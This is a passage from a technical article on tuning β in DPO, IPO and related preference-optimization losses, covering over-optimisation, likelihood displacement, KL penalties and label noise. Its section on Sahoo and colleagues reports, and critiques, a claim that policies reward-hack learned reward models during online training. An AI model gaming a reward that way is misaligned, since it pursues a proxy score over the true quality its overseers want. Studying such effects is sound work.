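| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100%, or a single vote | infinite | 5.0 |

With one vote per pair, every pair falls into the last row, so IPO gives a pair on which people would split almost evenly the same 5-nat target as a correction that almost everyone would accept. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) objects to this uniform target. It corresponds to an implicit reward margin of 0.5, which a 62% preference would justify, so IPO exaggerates weaker preferences and understates stronger ones.

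The objection needs a qualification, because Rho compares IPO with the true reward gap, which DPO can't recover from one hard label either. DPO's target is infinite for both the coin-toss and the correction. IPO's disadvantage appears when the data show how strong a preference is, through repeated votes or many similar pairs. IPO then treats a 99% preference almost the same as a 90% one, whereas DPO would move the policy about twice as far for the 99% preference.

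A fixed target can also leave the policy favouring the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens whenever the reference policy favours that response by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability. If the reference policy gives the rejected response 8 nats more log-probability, an IPO run at β = 0.1 can reach zero loss with that response still 3 nats ahead, or 20 times as likely. Differences of this size are easy to find between long texts. Hard-label DPO has no stopping point and would eventually reverse any such pair. The IPO result may not be a fault, since a strong KL penalty is supposed to preserve some of the reference policy's preferences.

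IPO's ranking also depends on how often each response appears in the dataset. If B supplied 60% of the responses in the four-response example, A would have the highest average win rate and IPO would rank it first, even though D beats A three times out of four. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed sampling distribution can rule out such failures for all possible preferences. They also show that when preferences grow steadily stronger with distance in the ranking, as they do under the Bradley-Terry model, sampling affects how concentrated the policy becomes but not the order in which it ranks responses.

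### IPO limits a ratio, not a distance

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, object that the DPO and IPO losses both depend on the two responses only through h. Multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves h unchanged.

In the blue-sky example, the policy reached h = 5 with log-probabilities of −18.5 for the correct answer and −22.5 for the wrong one. Subtracting 10 from each makes both answers 22,000 times less likely, but h is still 5 and the IPO loss at β = 0.1 is still zero. The lost probability goes to other responses, which no rater has judged. So a finite h doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence, and IPO's penalty can fail even when h exactly equals its target for every pair.

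Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a unique minimum, but only if the data cover every response the reference policy can produce. Their three-response example, described earlier, does not meet that condition, and neither does any realistic dataset of language-model outputs. Jiang and colleagues propose adding a loss term that raises the log-probability of the text used to train the reference model, so that the loss depends on the probability of a response and not only on a ratio of probabilities.

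Another remedy is to collect fresh data during training. Calandriello and colleagues warn that training on a fixed dataset can produce a policy that has a low loss but generates poor responses unlike any in the data. In their online version of IPO, the current policy generates both responses and a trained preference model labels which is better. If the policy drifts towards a new kind of text, that text starts to appear in the comparisons.

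Even then, the bound on h is relative to the reference policy. Some developers replace the reference with the latest model after each round of training, and at β = 0.1, ten rounds of 5 nats each could add up to 50 nats. Chen and colleagues prove that such loops can become unstable when the updates are aggressive and most of the data come from the current policy. The policy can oscillate if preferences form a cycle, or collapse onto a few responses if they form a strong ranking. They find similar behaviour in DPO and identify settings under which the loops converge.

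### How much of the argument applies to real training runs?

An infinite optimum matters only if training gets near it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit the damage, and the shape of the DPO loss slows progress toward the optimum. Under plain gradient descent on a single pair, raising the implied preference to 99% takes about ten times as many steps as raising it to 90%, and reaching 99.9% takes about ten times as many again.

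β also keeps some of its effect in a finite run. Suppose training at β = 0.1 stops when the implied preference reaches 90%, at h = 22. The same number of steps at the same learning rate would give h = 11 at β = 0.5. That is a smaller reduction than a soft label would produce, since the optimum for a 90% soft label falls from 22 to 4.4, but it is far from no reduction. Adam rescales shrinking gradients and so speeds up the later stages, which probably helps to explain why 18,000 steps were enough for the extreme policies in the bandit experiments.

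Language-model training is usually much gentler. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DPO became popular only after practitioners discovered that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. Longer training can still do harm. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), a Llama 3 model was trained with DPO to summarize posts, and by the second epoch it was winning well under half of its comparisons with the model it started from.

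A language model also differs from the bandit policy because it shares parameters across pairs. Suppose 80% of raters prefer short answers, and a dataset contains thousands of pairs that differ mainly in length, with one vote on each. If the model learns a general rule about length, the labels contradict each other, as in the three-response cycle, and the best gap for that rule is finite and close to the log-odds of 80% divided by β. Hard labels then behave much like soft ones. Label smoothing deliberately creates a similar contradiction by treating a small share of each label as flipped. This protection lasts only until the model learns to tell the pairs apart by other details and memorizes each vote, which a large network can do if it sees the same data often enough.

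Recent comparisons on language models don't show a consistent advantage for IPO over DPO, though IPO should do better if unbounded gaps were a serious problem in ordinary runs. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and compared several methods with his own, which uses a reward model to reweight each pair. His method's wins exceeded its losses by 65 to 68 percentage points against IPO and by 31 to 35 points against DPO. This indirectly suggests that IPO did worse than DPO, and Rho concludes that a uniform target is too rigid for the task.

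The choice of β may explain much of that result. Rho tuned every method over the same three values, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but the same β doesn't impose the same penalty in every method. At the same β, the optimal gap under DPO is about four times the gap under IPO for nearly even preferences, and the ratio is larger for stronger ones. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, searched a wider range. In all four of their setups, the best β for IPO was 0.005 or lower, which is below the lowest value Rho tried. The best values for DPO ranged from 0.003 to 0.05.

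When each method was tuned separately, the gap between them nearly vanished. On the same summarization dataset, Llama 3.2 3B won 91.2% of its comparisons after DPO and 91.4% after IPO, as judged by GPT-4o. On general instructions, the two methods were hard to distinguish statistically for the 3B model. For Mistral 7B, IPO had the best length-corrected score of eight methods on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests.

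IPO worked best with a β between 0.001 and 0.005, which puts its target at 100 to 500 nats. A short run at a learning rate of one in a million or less is unlikely to get that far. The finite target therefore probably had little effect in these runs, and the loss would have acted as a nearly constant push toward the label. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained mostly for a single epoch, so the near-tie they found is weak evidence about longer runs, where memorization becomes more likely and hard-label DPO should be at its weakest.

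## Does a larger β prevent overfitting in real training runs?

A larger β usually keeps a DPO-trained model closer to the reference policy and delays the point at which further training makes it worse, but doesn't remove that point. The argument about infinite optima applies to a run that never ends, whereas real runs last a few hundred or a few thousand steps. In runs that short, raising β can even move the policy further from the reference.

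### What β does before training converges

Each gradient step on a pair has a weight of β·σ(−βh), so a larger β speeds training up at first and slows it down later. A single hard-labelled pair shows how this plays out over a run. Suppose plain gradient descent takes small steps and the squared length of the gradient of h stays at a constant c. Then

dh/dt = c · β · σ(−βh)

where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Writing u for the implicit reward margin βh and integrating from h = 0 gives

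u + eᵘ = 1 + β²ct

The table shows the resulting gap h, in nats, after different amounts of training.

| β | ct = 1 | ct = 100 | ct = 10,000 | ct = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 44 | 457 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.4 | 46 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 6.3 | 16 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 4.6 | 9 | 14 |

The policy with the largest β has moved furthest at ct = 1, but the order has reversed by ct = 1,000,000. Early in training, h is about βct/2, so doubling β doubles h. Late in training, h is about log(β²ct)/β, so ten times as much training adds 2.3/β nats to h, which is 23 nats at β = 0.1 and 2.3 nats at β = 1.

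The equation also gives the β that moves the policy furthest in a run of a given length. This β brings the implicit reward margin to 2, an implied preference of 88%, and is about 0.29 at ct = 100 and 0.029 at ct = 10,000. If a run ends with margins well below 2, a slightly larger β would have moved the policy further. Raising β holds the policy back only when the margin is above 2. This is easy to check because most DPO software logs the average margin, but the threshold comes from a model with one pair, while real datasets have thousands of pairs that share parameters.

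Most language-model runs use Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. At the start every pair has the same weight, β/2, which this division cancels. The learning rate then sets the size of the first steps, which are about equally large at every β, so the early advantage of a large β mostly disappears. Later, Adam enlarges gradients that have become small. In the one-pair model this lets h keep growing fairly steadily instead of logarithmically, though more slowly when β is larger. With many pairs, Adam can't rescale each pair's gradient separately, so a larger β still shifts weight away from pairs that the policy already fits.

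The learning rate can therefore matter as much as β. Under plain gradient descent, doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the number of steps. Reporting β = 0.1 without the learning rate and the length of the run gives readers little information about how far the policy moved.

### Quality against distance from the reference

The usual way to look for over-optimisation is to plot true quality against the policy's KL divergence from the reference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this for RLHF. To avoid the cost of human labels, they let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score while they optimized against the second model. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve has the form

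gain = d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL

and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With b above zero, the curve rises, peaks and falls. It returns to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that the same curve would appear. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used about 92,000 preference pairs to train the models to summarize Reddit posts, with seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose hinge loss falls to zero once a pair's margin reaches 1. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

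Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. β clearly affected the final KL in these runs, even though it does not control the KL at the optimum for hard labels. When β was small, the win rate typically peaked about a quarter of the way through the epoch, then dropped while the KL kept growing.

A quarter of an epoch was about 180 steps at their batch size of 128, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The policy hadn't yet trained on any pair twice, so memorized labels can hardly explain the decline. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, similarly distinguish overfitting from over-optimisation, which arises because the policy starts to produce responses that the dataset doesn't cover, and the labels contain no information about how good those responses are.

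Rafailov and colleagues suggest a way a small β could make this worse. A language model writes one token at a time, and DPO can be read as giving every partial response a value, a kind of soft average over its possible continuations. With a large β, this value is close to an ordinary average weighted by the reference policy, and with a small β, it is close to the value of the best continuation. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely continuations. The model gives 999 of them a value of 0 and wrongly gives the other, which never appeared in training, a value of 1. The soft average is 0.002 at β = 1, 0.31 at β = 0.1 and 0.93 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, a single mistake about unseen text is enough to make the partial response look good.

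At the same β, IPO reached lower KL than DPO and was less prone to over-optimisation, showing little or none with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This is partly because the same β imposes a stricter penalty in IPO by construction. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger ones at the same settings and began to get worse almost immediately.

A large β also didn't stop the models from learning a shallow rule. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a summary predicted its implicit reward better in smaller models and in runs with a tighter KL constraint. They hypothesize that a model that can change only a little learns the simplest feature available. A large β may therefore reduce how much the model changes overall but increase the share of that change related to length.

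The training metrics were also not a reliable guide to when to stop. Within each model size, the share of pairs the model ranked correctly had no visible relationship with its win rate, and DPO's loss was no more informative. A developer who tunes β by validation loss could easily pick a model that writes worse summaries.

The exact shape of the curves is uncertain. Each win rate is based on 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points. The formula from RLHF fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL did about as well, so the data don't show which formula is correct. The rise and fall itself looks more reliable, because it also appeared with Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

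### Stopping early can replace a larger β

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, ran a similar sweep using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold model. They relabelled a summarization dataset with it, then trained much smaller policies on the new labels for 20,000 steps. As with the Pythia models, quality rose and then fell as KL increased. The curves for different losses looked alike, peaking at similar quality and similar KL.

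For the DPO loss, they also separated the results by β. Runs at β = 0.01 tended to drift to a high KL and get worse, while runs at β = 100 stayed so close to the starting model that they never reached the best quality. Between these extremes, the curves for neighbouring values of β joined with almost no gap, so a small β and a short run could give the same KL and win rate as a larger β and a longer run. Values near 1 gave the best results over the whole run, so β was not interchangeable with run length, but much of its effect was on how soon the policy reached its peak.

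Differences in learning rate and number of training steps may explain why recommended values of β differ so much. Tang and colleagues found the best DPO checkpoints at a β of around 10 with the gold labels, and between 0.1 and 1 with the original human labels and a different judge. In the shorter runs by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best values were 0.05 or lower. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was at least 0.2 in the gold-label sweep, compared with about 0.0004 in the Pythia runs. This comparison is rough because the models and optimizers differed. However, the one-pair equation also implies that longer or faster training requires a larger β to keep the gap the same.

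### The penalty applies only to responses in the dataset

The RLHF penalty and the DPO penalty share a coefficient but act on different text. Tang and colleagues show this by approximating the loss near the start of training, when βh is small. For DPO the approximation is

loss ≈ 0.69 − βh/2 + β²h²/8

The middle term rewards a wider gap, and the last term penalizes any gap, positive or negative. This squared term keeps the policy near the reference, and it covers only the pairs in the dataset. The gradient of the true KL divergence has the same squared form, but it averages over responses that the current policy generates. At the start of training, these may resemble the responses in the dataset. As the policy changes, it generates responses that are not in any pair, and the DPO penalty does not cover them.

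A toy example shows how much the squared penalty and the KL divergence can differ. The reference distribution has three humps, and the policy is a copy of it that can only slide left or right. Both penalties are zero when the policy hasn't moved, but the squared penalty, measured at fixed data points, also has local minima far from the start. Gradient descent on the squared penalty could settle at one of these and leave a large KL divergence.

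In a summarization experiment using IPO's squared loss, the KL and the squared penalty moved together when β was large. The KL ranged from about 0.3 to 32 nats and the squared penalty from about 0.03 to 3. Both ranges span a factor of about 100, with the KL about ten times as large throughout, although Tang and colleagues describe the KL as varying far more drastically. When β was small, the squared penalty grew quickly and became a poor predictor of the KL. So β restrains the policy most reliably when it is large enough that the policy hardly leaves the region where the data lie, and least reliably in the runs that drift furthest.

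### How both responses can lose probability

Both responses in a pair can lose probability while h grows. *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect likelihood displacement, following Razin and colleagues.

The reason is that one set of parameters controls both responses. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l, so for a small step

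- the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to g_w·g_w − g_w·g_l
- the rejected response's log-probability changes in proportion to g_w·g_l − g_l·g_l
- h changes in proportion to the squared length of g_w − g_l

A step can't lower h, but it lowers the probability of the preferred response whenever the overlap g_w·g_l is larger than g_w·g_w. For example, if g_w·g_w is 1, g_w·g_l is 2 and g_l·g_l is 5, a step lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 1 unit and that of the rejected response by 3, so h rises by 2. β only scales the common factor in front of all three changes, so for a single pair under plain gradient descent, it can change how fast the probabilities move but not in which direction.

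Rafailov and colleagues tracked where the lost probability went in a toy problem small enough to list every possible response. Each response was a path through a tree with three choices at each step. They trained a small recurrent network to imitate three paths, then trained it on one preference between two of them. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, a substantial share of the probability moved to paths that weren't in the training data, often to just a few of them. Trends were similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, so a fifty-fold increase in β didn't prevent this shift. The DPO results varied a lot between repeated runs, as one would expect if many different policies fit the label equally well. Training on one pair is an extreme case, but preference datasets are also tiny compared with the number of responses a language model can write.

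Some fall in the preferred responses' probability is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, so these responses resemble the reference model's own output. The average of log(π/π_ref) over that model's own output equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. For example, if the reference model writes two kinds of summary equally often and training shifts the split to 84% and 16%, the average log-ratio over the reference model's summaries is −0.31, even if the shift is an improvement.

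Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate of the summaries against how far the preferred response's log-probability fell during training. Win rate again peaked at a moderate fall and was lower when the fall was large. A fall therefore doesn't prove that training has failed, and a developer can't tell just from seeing one which side of the peak the model is on.

### AdaDPO and the comparison at matched β

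Chen and colleagues study a related imbalance. DPO's gradients with respect to the log-probabilities of the two responses are equal in size, but its gradient with respect to the probability itself is larger for the less likely response. When the preferred response has a probability of 10% and the rejected one 2%, the gradient on the rejected one is five times as large. They argue that DPO therefore learns mainly to avoid bad answers. Their method, AdaDPO, leaves β unchanged for the rejected response but multiplies it for the preferred response by a factor that grows as the policy comes to favour that response. In their experiments, the factor uses per-token averages and can't exceed 2.

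One experiment compared AdaDPO with DPO by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one epoch with each method, at every combination of four learning rates and four values of β from 0.005 to 0.1. On AlpacaEval 2, AdaDPO had the higher length-corrected win rate at 13 of the 16 settings, and its best result was 48.3% against 46.4% for DPO. AdaDPO had the higher uncorrected win rate at only 9 of the 16 settings, close to the 8 expected by chance. DPO did slightly better on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical queries, though the confidence intervals overlap.

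Chen and colleagues conclude from this that gradient balance limits DPO's length-corrected performance more than careful tuning of β does. The evidence is weak. The two methods' best scores differ by 1.9 points, each with a standard error of 1.8, and all the runs use one model and one dataset. Runs with the same β are also only loosely comparable, because the preferred response's coefficient can be twice as large under AdaDPO. The cap on that coefficient is itself a tuning choice. At β = 0.01, raising it from 2 to 2.5 lowered the length-corrected win rate from 44.2% to 40.5%, a bigger difference than the one between the two methods' best scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that AdaDPO may also reduce likelihood displacement, but they leave the test to future work.

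### Why a KL penalty may be too weak for rare responses

Huang and colleagues make a more basic objection. They argue that even if the policy reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the KL penalty is too lenient on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Reward estimates are least reliable for these responses because few of them appear in the data, so a penalty that guards against bad estimates should be most severe for them.

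Suppose the reference policy produces a response once in 10,000 attempts, and the data mistakenly make it look one unit of reward better than every other response. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalized optimum multiplies the response's odds by about 22,000, so the policy gives it 69% of the time. The KL divergence is 5.7 nats, which at this β gives a penalty of 0.57, less than the 0.69 gain in expected reward. The penalty is working as designed when it allows this change, even though the gain comes entirely from the error in the data.

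Their remedy adds a second penalty, the χ²-divergence, which depends on the average of π/π_ref rather than the average of its logarithm. In the example, that average would be over 4,700, and no plausible reward could outweigh the resulting penalty. The new method, χPO, requires changing one line of DPO code. It replaces log(π/π_ref) in the loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and clips extreme margins. At the same β, the χPO optimum raises the rare response's probability from 0.01% to 0.09%.

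If rewards span a range R, the KL penalty allows ratios of up to about exp(R/β), and χPO allows about 1 + R/β. With R = 1, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the first limit from 22,000 to 485 million and the second from 11 to 21, so β gives much finer control in χPO. However, a rare response that really is better also gains very little under χPO unless β is tiny.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO, with a suitable β, performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n preference pairs. For DPO, they construct a problem in which no β reduces the error below about 1/log n. At these rates, going from 1,000 pairs to a million would halve DPO's error and cut χPO's by a factor of about 32. In that problem, a β below 1/(2 log n), which is about 0.07 for 1,000 pairs, lets DPO overfit to noise,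 and a larger β keeps the policy too close to the reference.

The guarantee assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, and rewards lie within a known range. It also assumes that the network can represent the ideal policy, implicit rewards stay bounded, and training finds the best fit to the data. Many preference datasets contain responses written by other models, which violates the assumption that responses come from the reference policy. Assuming that training finds the best fit also ignores the effects of step sizes and early stopping.

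The bound is also weakest for sharp preferences. It contains a factor of e^(2R), and R must be at least as large as the log-odds of the most lopsided preference. If no preference exceeds 90%, the factor can be as low as 81. A single 99% preference raises it to at least 9,801, and offsetting that increase would take about 15,000 times as many pairs, all else being equal. Without a specific target policy, the theoretically recommended β grows with the same factor and falls with the square root of the number of pairs. Four times as many pairs would therefore halve β, and a wider range of rewards would increase it. These are worst-case bounds, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

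Huang and colleagues also tried both methods on Reddit summarization, with three random seeds per setting.

| β | Epochs | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

After one epoch, DPO produced a useful model at β = 0.05 and a ruined one at β = 0.005. But even at β = 0.05, DPO lost 18 points by the fourth epoch, while χPO lost about half as much. With each method at its best setting, the difference between them is well within the noise, so χPO mainly protects against a poor choice of β or too many epochs. The table has no results for DPO above β = 0.05, where it might have lost less over four epochs.

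A popular alternative is to add an ordinary fine-tuning loss to DPO so that preferred responses can't lose too much probability. Huang and colleagues show that this combination fails on the same constructed problem. Earlier proofs in its favour assumed that any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed, which isn't true of a language model with a fixed architecture. The combination may still help in practice, since a worst-case example is weak evidence about typical datasets.

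### Can a cautious first stage make later training worse?

Some developers follow DPO with online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new responses and a learned reward model scores them. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a larger β in the DPO stage leads to more reward hacking in the online stage, even though starting from a model that has stayed close to the reference seems safe.

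Sahoo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, at β = 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then trained each of the three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. They used accuracy on the problems to measure true quality. To quantify hacking, they divided the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward, and added up the difference over the run wherever it was positive. The total was 31 at β = 0.31, 43 at β = 1.0 and 146 at β = 2.38.

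This ordering of three totals is weak evidence, since it would occur one time in six if β had no effect. All three β values are also well above the usual 0.1. The online stage had its own penalty, with a strength proportional to the same β, so the comparison can't separate β's effect on DPO from the effect of the later penalty.

A more serious problem is that the hacking measure may have been almost unable to give the run with the smallest β a bad score. In that run, the difference fell as low as −3 million, which would fit a starting accuracy of exactly zero. The formula would then divide by roughly one ten-millionth, turning an accuracy of 36% into 3 million. If the starting accuracy was zero, any correct answer later in the run produced a hugely negative difference, which the total counts as zero.

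The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also weak. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a large β makes the DPO model's output less varied, which pushes it into regions where the reward models are unreliable. But the three DPO models had almost identical entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the high-β model's responses were closer to the reward models' training data. The scores for those responses did differ more between reward models, with an average spread of 2.09 against 1.80. The paper's proof that entropy falls as β rises ends with a positive derivative, which would mean that entropy rises. The positive sign is correct when the reference policy is uniform, because a larger β keeps the policy closer to the uniform distribution, which has the highest entropy.

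Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that three values of β and one family of models are too few to generalize from. A fairer test would hold the online penalty constant, repeat each run with several seeds, and report reward and accuracy separately. Until someone runs this test, there is little reason to choose a smaller β in DPO to help later online training.

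## How should β change when some labels are wrong?

Whether to raise or lower β when some labels are wrong depends on how much evidence the model has about each preference. When it has little, the common advice to raise β makes sense. ZeroEntropy's glossary entry *DPO (Direct Preference Optimization)*, for example, recommends a higher β for noisier or smaller datasets, to prevent overfitting to spurious patterns, and a lower one for large, clean datasets. But when the model has plenty of evidence, wrong labels already reduce how far the policy moves from the reference model, so recovering the raters' true preferences requires a smaller β than it would with clean labels.

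### Random flips shrink the move by themselves

Suppose a share p of raters prefers response A to response B, and recording errors reverse a random share q of the labels. A label in favour of A is then either a correctly recorded vote for A or a reversed vote for B, so the share of labels in favour of A is

p′ = (1−q)p + q(1−p)

With p = 90% and q = 20%, this gives 74%. At β = 0.1, the DPO optimum for h falls from 22 nats to 10.5. The table shows the same calculation for other values of p, with q still at 20%.

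| Raters who prefer A | Labels for A | Optimal h without flips | Optimal h with flips | β that restores the original optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 4.1 | 2.4 | 0.059 |
| 70% | 62% | 8.5 | 4.9 | 0.058 |
| 90% | 74% | 22 | 10.5 | 0.048 |
| 99% | 79% | 46 | 13.5 | 0.029 |
| 100% | 80% | infinite | 13.9 | none |

When a fifth of the labels are wrong (q = 0.2), flips multiply the log-odds of a nearly even preference by 1−2q, or 0.6. They shrink the log-odds of strong preferences much more, because no preference can appear stronger than 80%. A smaller β can therefore offset the shrinkage for one strength of preference, but not for all strengths at once.

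Noise is easier to undo when it comes from raters' uncertainty. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) also considers this case, in which uncertainty divides the log-odds of every preference by the same constant. Dividing β by that constant reverses the effect exactly. Unlike random flips, which are equally common on easy and difficult pairs, uncertain raters' mistakes occur mostly on close calls.

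Errors can also favour one side. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives a version of the formula with a separate flip rate for each direction. Suppose hurried raters pick the longer answer in 30% of the cases where they would prefer the shorter one, and the shorter answer in 10% of the cases where they would prefer the longer one. If their true preferences are evenly split, 60% of the labels will favour the longer answer, and DPO at β = 0.1 will push the policy 4 nats towards it. A larger β reduces this push, but no finite β removes it.

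### What happens when the model memorizes a wrong label

Flipped labels cancel out only if the model treats many labels as evidence about the same preference. Suppose all raters agree, errors reverse 10% of the labels, and the model learns a general rule that predicts the right answer. Once the rule implies a 90% preference for the right answer, each correctly labelled pair has a gradient weight of 0.1β and each flipped pair has a weight of 0.9β. There are nine correct pairs for every flipped one, so their gradients cancel and the rule stops getting stronger.

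After that, the model can reduce the loss further only by memorizing individual pairs, and memorizing the flipped pairs reduces it most. Once the model has memorized a flipped pair, the label has the same effect as any other hard label, so DPO keeps widening the gap in favour of the worse response. A larger β slows this late in training, but it slows the learning of correct labels just as much and makes the gap from the general rule level off at a smaller value.

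### How much evidence decides the direction

The earlier estimate of how β should depend on the number of votes also works with flipped labels. For a close comparison with m votes, it multiplied the observed log-odds by m/(m+4).

Flips change this in two ways. The observed log-odds are now too small by a factor of 1−2q, which calls for a smaller β. Each vote also carries less information, which calls for a larger one. Writing a for 1−2q, the best multiplier becomes

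ma/(ma² + 4)

This is larger than m/(m+4) whenever ma is greater than 4, in which case β should fall. With 20% of labels flipped, β should stay the same at about seven votes. With three votes, it should be about a fifth higher than it would be without flips. With 12 votes it should be 13% lower, and with 100 votes 36% lower.

The break-even point depends on the assumed spread of true preferences, and would be lower if raters usually had strong preferences. The direction of the result is more useful than the exact number. A preference dataset may contain thousands of labels that bear on a general question, such as whether raters like polite answers, and only one that bears on a detail of a particular pair. Label noise is a reason to lower β for the general question and raise it for the detail, but a DPO run normally uses the same β for both.

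### How many labels are wrong?

Estimates of label noise vary widely even for a single dataset. Im and Li cite earlier research that puts the noise at 25% to 30% in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) trained on the same data with a method that takes the flip rate as an input. They tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and got the best accuracy on held-out pairs at 10%. This tuning result doesn't directly measure the error rate, and the held-out labels presumably contain errors too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5% to 20% as a rule of thumb for most human annotation.

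Some of this variation comes from what counts as an error. When raters split 90 to 10, one vote in ten goes against the majority even if every rater reports their view accurately. Disagreement between raters therefore overstates the flip rate. The designers in *DesignPref* agreed on the winner 62% of the time. If every pair had one right answer and all disagreement came from independent mistakes, each designer would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Much of their disagreement was probably a matter of taste, so the true error rate should be lower.

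A developer can't tell from the labels alone how β should change. If 74% of labels favour A, the true preference for A could be 90% with 20% of labels flipped, or 74% with none flipped. These cases call for different policies, and the developer needs outside evidence to choose between them, such as careful raters' rechecks of a sample of pairs.

### Hedging against flips or undoing them

Two modified versions of the DPO loss take the flip rate q as an input but use it in opposite ways. Conservative DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, is a form of label smoothing. It gives the recorded order a weight of 1−q and the reverse order a weight of q. Reversing a pair changes the logistic loss by exactly βh, so the result simplifies to

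conservative loss = −log σ(βh) + q · βh

The added term penalizes a wide gap, and for a single pair the loss is lowest at h = log((1−q)/q)/β. At β = 0.1, that is 22 nats for q = 10%, 13.9 for 20% and 4.1 for 40%. Because this value is finite, β controls h, which it doesn't do with ordinary hard labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues propose robust DPO, which subtracts the expected effect of the flips. Writing ℓ(h) for the ordinary DPO loss, −log σ(βh), their version is

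robust loss = [(1−q) · ℓ(h) − q · ℓ(−h)] / (1−2q)

which simplifies to

robust loss = −log σ(βh) − q/(1−2q) · βh

They prove that this loss, averaged over random flips, equals the DPO loss on the original labels. In the earlier example, the loss corrects the observed 74% to 90% and restores the target of 22 nats.

For a single pair, however, the robust loss keeps falling without limit as h grows, in nearly a straight line, while the ordinary DPO loss levels off at zero. The robust loss's gradient weight never drops below βq/(1−2q), which is β/3 for q = 20% and 2β for q = 40%. In ordinary DPO, the weight starts at β/2 and falls toward zero.

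The table compares the optimal gaps at β = 0.1 when 90% of raters prefer A and errors flip 20% of labels.

| Loss | Optimum over many labels (nats) | Optimum for a single label (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10.5 | infinite |
| Conservative DPO | 5.9 | 13.9 |
| Robust DPO | 22 | infinite |

Flipped labels weaken the average preference, and conservative DPO weakens it further. For the averaged labels, conservative DPO has the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to about 0.18, while robust DPO has the same effect as lowering it to about 0.048. Conservative DPO therefore suits a developer who thinks noise calls for a larger β, and robust DPO suits one who wants to recover the original preferences.

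Robust DPO is riskier than ordinary DPO if the model memorizes pairs. In the earlier one-pair calculation, with ct = 10,000 and β = 0.1, it reaches about 345 nats for q = 20%, compared with 46 for ordinary DPO. Raising β to 0.5 increases robust DPO's figure to about 1,670 nats, because the constant part of the push is proportional to β. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that robust DPO pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, but point out that it also pushes harder in the right direction on correct pairs, and there are more of those.

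Overestimating q is also dangerous. If the true preference is 74% and no labels are wrong, robust DPO with q = 20% trains the policy as if the preference were 90%. If more than 80% of the labels favour A, the loss has no finite optimum, however many labels there are.

Chowdhury and colleagues also consider a third loss, the exact likelihood of the noisy label:

−log[(1−q) · σ(βh) + q · σ(−βh)]

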